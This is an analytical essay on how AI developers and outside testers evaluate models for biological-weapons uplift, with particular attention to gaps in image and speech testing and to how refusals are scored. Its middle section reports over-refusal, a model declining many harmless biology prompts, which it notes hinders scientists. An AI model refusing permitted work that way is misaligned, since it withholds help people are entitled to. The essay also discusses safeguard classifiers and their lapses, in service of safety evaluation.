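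The sceptics have some experimental support. Novices in the trial by Hong and colleagues got only modest help at the bench from models that did very well on written questions. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a smaller study from 2024, in which eight people tried basic laboratory protocols with Claude or with only the internet. Anthropic saw no sign of uplift, but all the participants did surprisingly well, which left the model little room to help. Anthropic took their performance as a hint that tacit knowledge may be less of a barrier than many people think, but acknowledged that the study was not strong evidence about uplift either way.

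Anthropic's written trials had more worrying results. Participants had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, and those with Claude Opus 4 scored much higher and made far fewer critical mistakes than those with only the internet. Anthropic called such text-based trials "imperfect proxies" for real situations, and it included "subtle visual cues" in its description of tacit knowledge. It contrasted its results with a 2023 experiment of similar design, apparently RAND's, which had found no significant difference. Such a finding applies only to the models tested and can be out of date within two years.

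False alarms also do harm, which weakens the case for acting on every bad result. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes 542 prompts used to measure whether models refuse hazardous biology questions and answer harmless ones. One Anthropic model answered only about 37% of the harmless prompts until early November 2026, when the share rose to about 57%. The remaining refusals hinder scientists. Someone who believes the lower half of the table is realistic could therefore accept everything said above about images and still object to strict safeguards.

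An image benchmark wouldn't settle that argument. It might raise the detection rate, but like any benchmark it would leave out the user, so its false-alarm rate could be just as high.

### OpenAI's current tests

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes two capability thresholds for biology. A model reaches "High" if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. It reaches "Critical" if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering cycle without a person.

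OpenAI uses four main tests for the High threshold. It mentions images in one of them and does not mention audio or video in any.

| Test | Questions | Input described | OpenAI's threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | Text, sometimes with an image | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Protocol questions, short answers | 108 | Text | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
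| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | Text | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | Text | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed three of the four thresholds after the adjustment for refusals, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution. Besides the image test, Astra passed two of the three written tests, so OpenAI did not need to know how well Astra interprets photographs before applying safeguards.

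OpenAI thinks the tacit-knowledge set and TroubleshootingBench may be too easy for current models to be useful, and is considering retiring both. If it retired them without replacing them, that would leave the virology test, on which Astra scores above the threshold, and the protocol questions, on which it scores below. The High rating would then depend much more on the virology test, the only one that includes images. OpenAI reports a single score for that test, covering questions with and without images.

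#### Refusals and missing images

Refusals can hide a model's ability, much as a missing modality can. OpenAI counts every refusal as a correct answer, which gives an upper limit on what the model could have scored.

OpenAI has since released a version of the model that provides a partial check on this method. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights as Astra but refuses fewer biology questions, and OpenAI offers it only to approved organisations. On what appears to be the same tacit-knowledge test, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of questions, compared with 29.2% for Astra. Without credit for refusals, GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 78.3%, 15 points more than Astra. Counting its refusals as correct raised its score to 85.0%, so Astra's upper limit of 90.0% was probably somewhat too high.

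OpenAI's 80% threshold lies between 78.3% and 85.0%, so even the more permissive version leaves some doubt about whether the model passes. That doubt is limited to a range of less than 7 points, but OpenAI gives no similar range for what images or speech might add. A paired test with and without photographs could provide one for images.

A test's name doesn't reliably indicate which inputs the model received. In 2025, for example, OpenAI did text-only runs of its "multimodal" virology set. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) has a section called "Multi-select Virology Troubleshooting", but that name describes only how the model answers, not whether it sees images.

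Scores should be reported with the test conditions, including any differences in whether models or people received images. SecureBio had tested Astra on several biology benchmarks, and Infobae reports that OpenAI recently lowered one of the results from 61.6% to 59.2% because Astra had been able to search the web and the comparison models had not.

#### The Critical threshold

A gap in the tests could matter more at the Critical level, where Astra's results were reassuring. In four tests, Astra had to predict the results of unpublished experiments, mostly from sequences and measurements, and it did not reach the threshold on any of them. In a test of protein function, for example, it scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60. OpenAI calls several of these thresholds preliminary and says setting them is difficult.

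Photographs would probably add little to these tasks, because the relevant information is already in letters and numbers. The tests also omit the physical part of the engineering cycle, which is more important. They measure whether a model can help with design, so a poor result doesn't directly show how well it could run an experiment through automated equipment.

OpenAI has begun to explore that question. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test by Sequitur Research of how much of a laboratory workflow the newer GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out on its own. The test was simulated and involved harmless organisms, so it still leaves out much of what goes wrong with real samples and equipment.

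GPT-6.2 brought no large change in measured biological ability. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that OpenAI again rated its new models High in biology, with slightly lower scores on the High-level tests and small net progress on the Critical-level ones. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) also found mixed changes and no distinct jump in biological ability.

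### Anthropic and other testers

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 also combines image-based and written tests, listing "Multimodal virology" alongside long-form virology tasks and trials with people. *Section 2*, an online summary of the biology results for the later Claude Mythos Preview, reports multimodal test scores of 57.4% for that model and 48.3% for Opus 4.6.

These scores have since become less important to Anthropic's decisions. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that Anthropic already treats several Claude models as able to give people with basic technical backgrounds significant help with known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's assessment now focuses on whether a model could replace expert researchers or meaningfully speed up their work. The automated tests it introduced for this purpose include an RNA design task, which involves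 sequences, as OpenAI's Critical tests do.

Some models have fewer modalities to test. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, accepts text and images and produces only text, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). A developer can't give such a model a video directly, though an app could send it a series of frames or a transcript of the user's speech. Tests with text and images therefore cover every type of input the model itself accepts. The same tests would leave out speech and video for a model like GPT-4o, which OpenAI built to process those as well.

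Developers may also draw conclusions about one model from tests of another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed. This is a sensible way to avoid repeating every test, but any conclusion about biology that rests on the comparison has the same gaps as the earlier tests. The newer model might also be better with images than its overall ranking suggests.

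Other companies had published much less when Ho and Berg surveyed them in mid-2025. Ho and Berg considered the biological evaluations of Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 4 less comprehensive than those of Anthropic and OpenAI. They knew of nothing published on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had run any biological evaluations. Where a company publishes nothing, a careful text-only test would be a large improvement, and the lack of images is a minor concern by comparison.

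Government bodies can test models before release without relying on a developer's choice of questions. Anthropic credits the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation with such testing, but doesn't say whether it included images or speech. According to the Astra card, the UK institute's contributions included tests of alignment and of how easily people can monitor the model's reasoning, while SecureBio did the outside assessment of the model's biological ability.

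Britain has also set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, partly to ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the lab will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million committed by OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab could afford a large trial comparing text with images and speech, but its independence would need protection because two of its main funders make the models it might test.

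### Does the gap matter once a model has safeguards?

Another test showing that a model can help beginners would change very little if the model already has High-level safeguards. Finding that photographs make Astra 10 points more accurate at troubleshooting would confirm a decision OpenAI has already made, so evaluators with a limited budget could reasonably spend it elsewhere.

The gap matters again if a developer wants to relax those safeguards. OpenAI says that further evidence from wet-lab uplift studies "may ultimately change this conclusion" about Astra's High rating. If a large trial found no uplift but its participants could only type, that would be good evidence that typed help is not enough for beginners. It would still be a poor reason to remove protections from a product that also accepts photographs. Removing safeguards, unlike applying them, requires tests that cover every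 kind of input users can send.

Safeguards also have to work in every modality. OpenAI runs separate tests in which a disallowed request combines text with an image, and checks whether the model's response is safe. These tests don't measure the model's capabilities, as the virology questions do, so neither can replace the other. Anthropic has described classifiers that monitor inputs and outputs in real time and block a narrow class of harmful information. If a developer tests such classifiers only on typed requests, it learns little about how they handle photographs.

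Safeguards can also weaken between versions. When SecureBio tested an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra with its system-level classifiers switched off, the model rarely refused requests on one hazardous benchmark, although earlier pre-release models had refused requests on it. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout. A developer can't assume that protections carry over from one version to the next, and assuming that they carry over from text to images seems at least as risky.

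Some users get a model with fewer safeguards. OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind-6, and Anthropic offers verified organisations Claude Mythos 5.2, which TecAdmin describes as the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards. The developers rely more on vetting customers for these models, and OpenAI also requires qualified people to review GPT-Rosalind-6's output before it informs experiments. What these models can do with a photograph matters more because they are less likely to refuse, but their users are mostly trained scientists, for whom photographs may add less.

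Untested modalities matter most for models that score just below a threshold on written tests and so receive no special safeguards. If such a model proved much more helpful when given photographs, a developer that runs it on its own servers could add protections the same day. If the model were open-weight, the developer could not add protections to copies that people had already downloaded.
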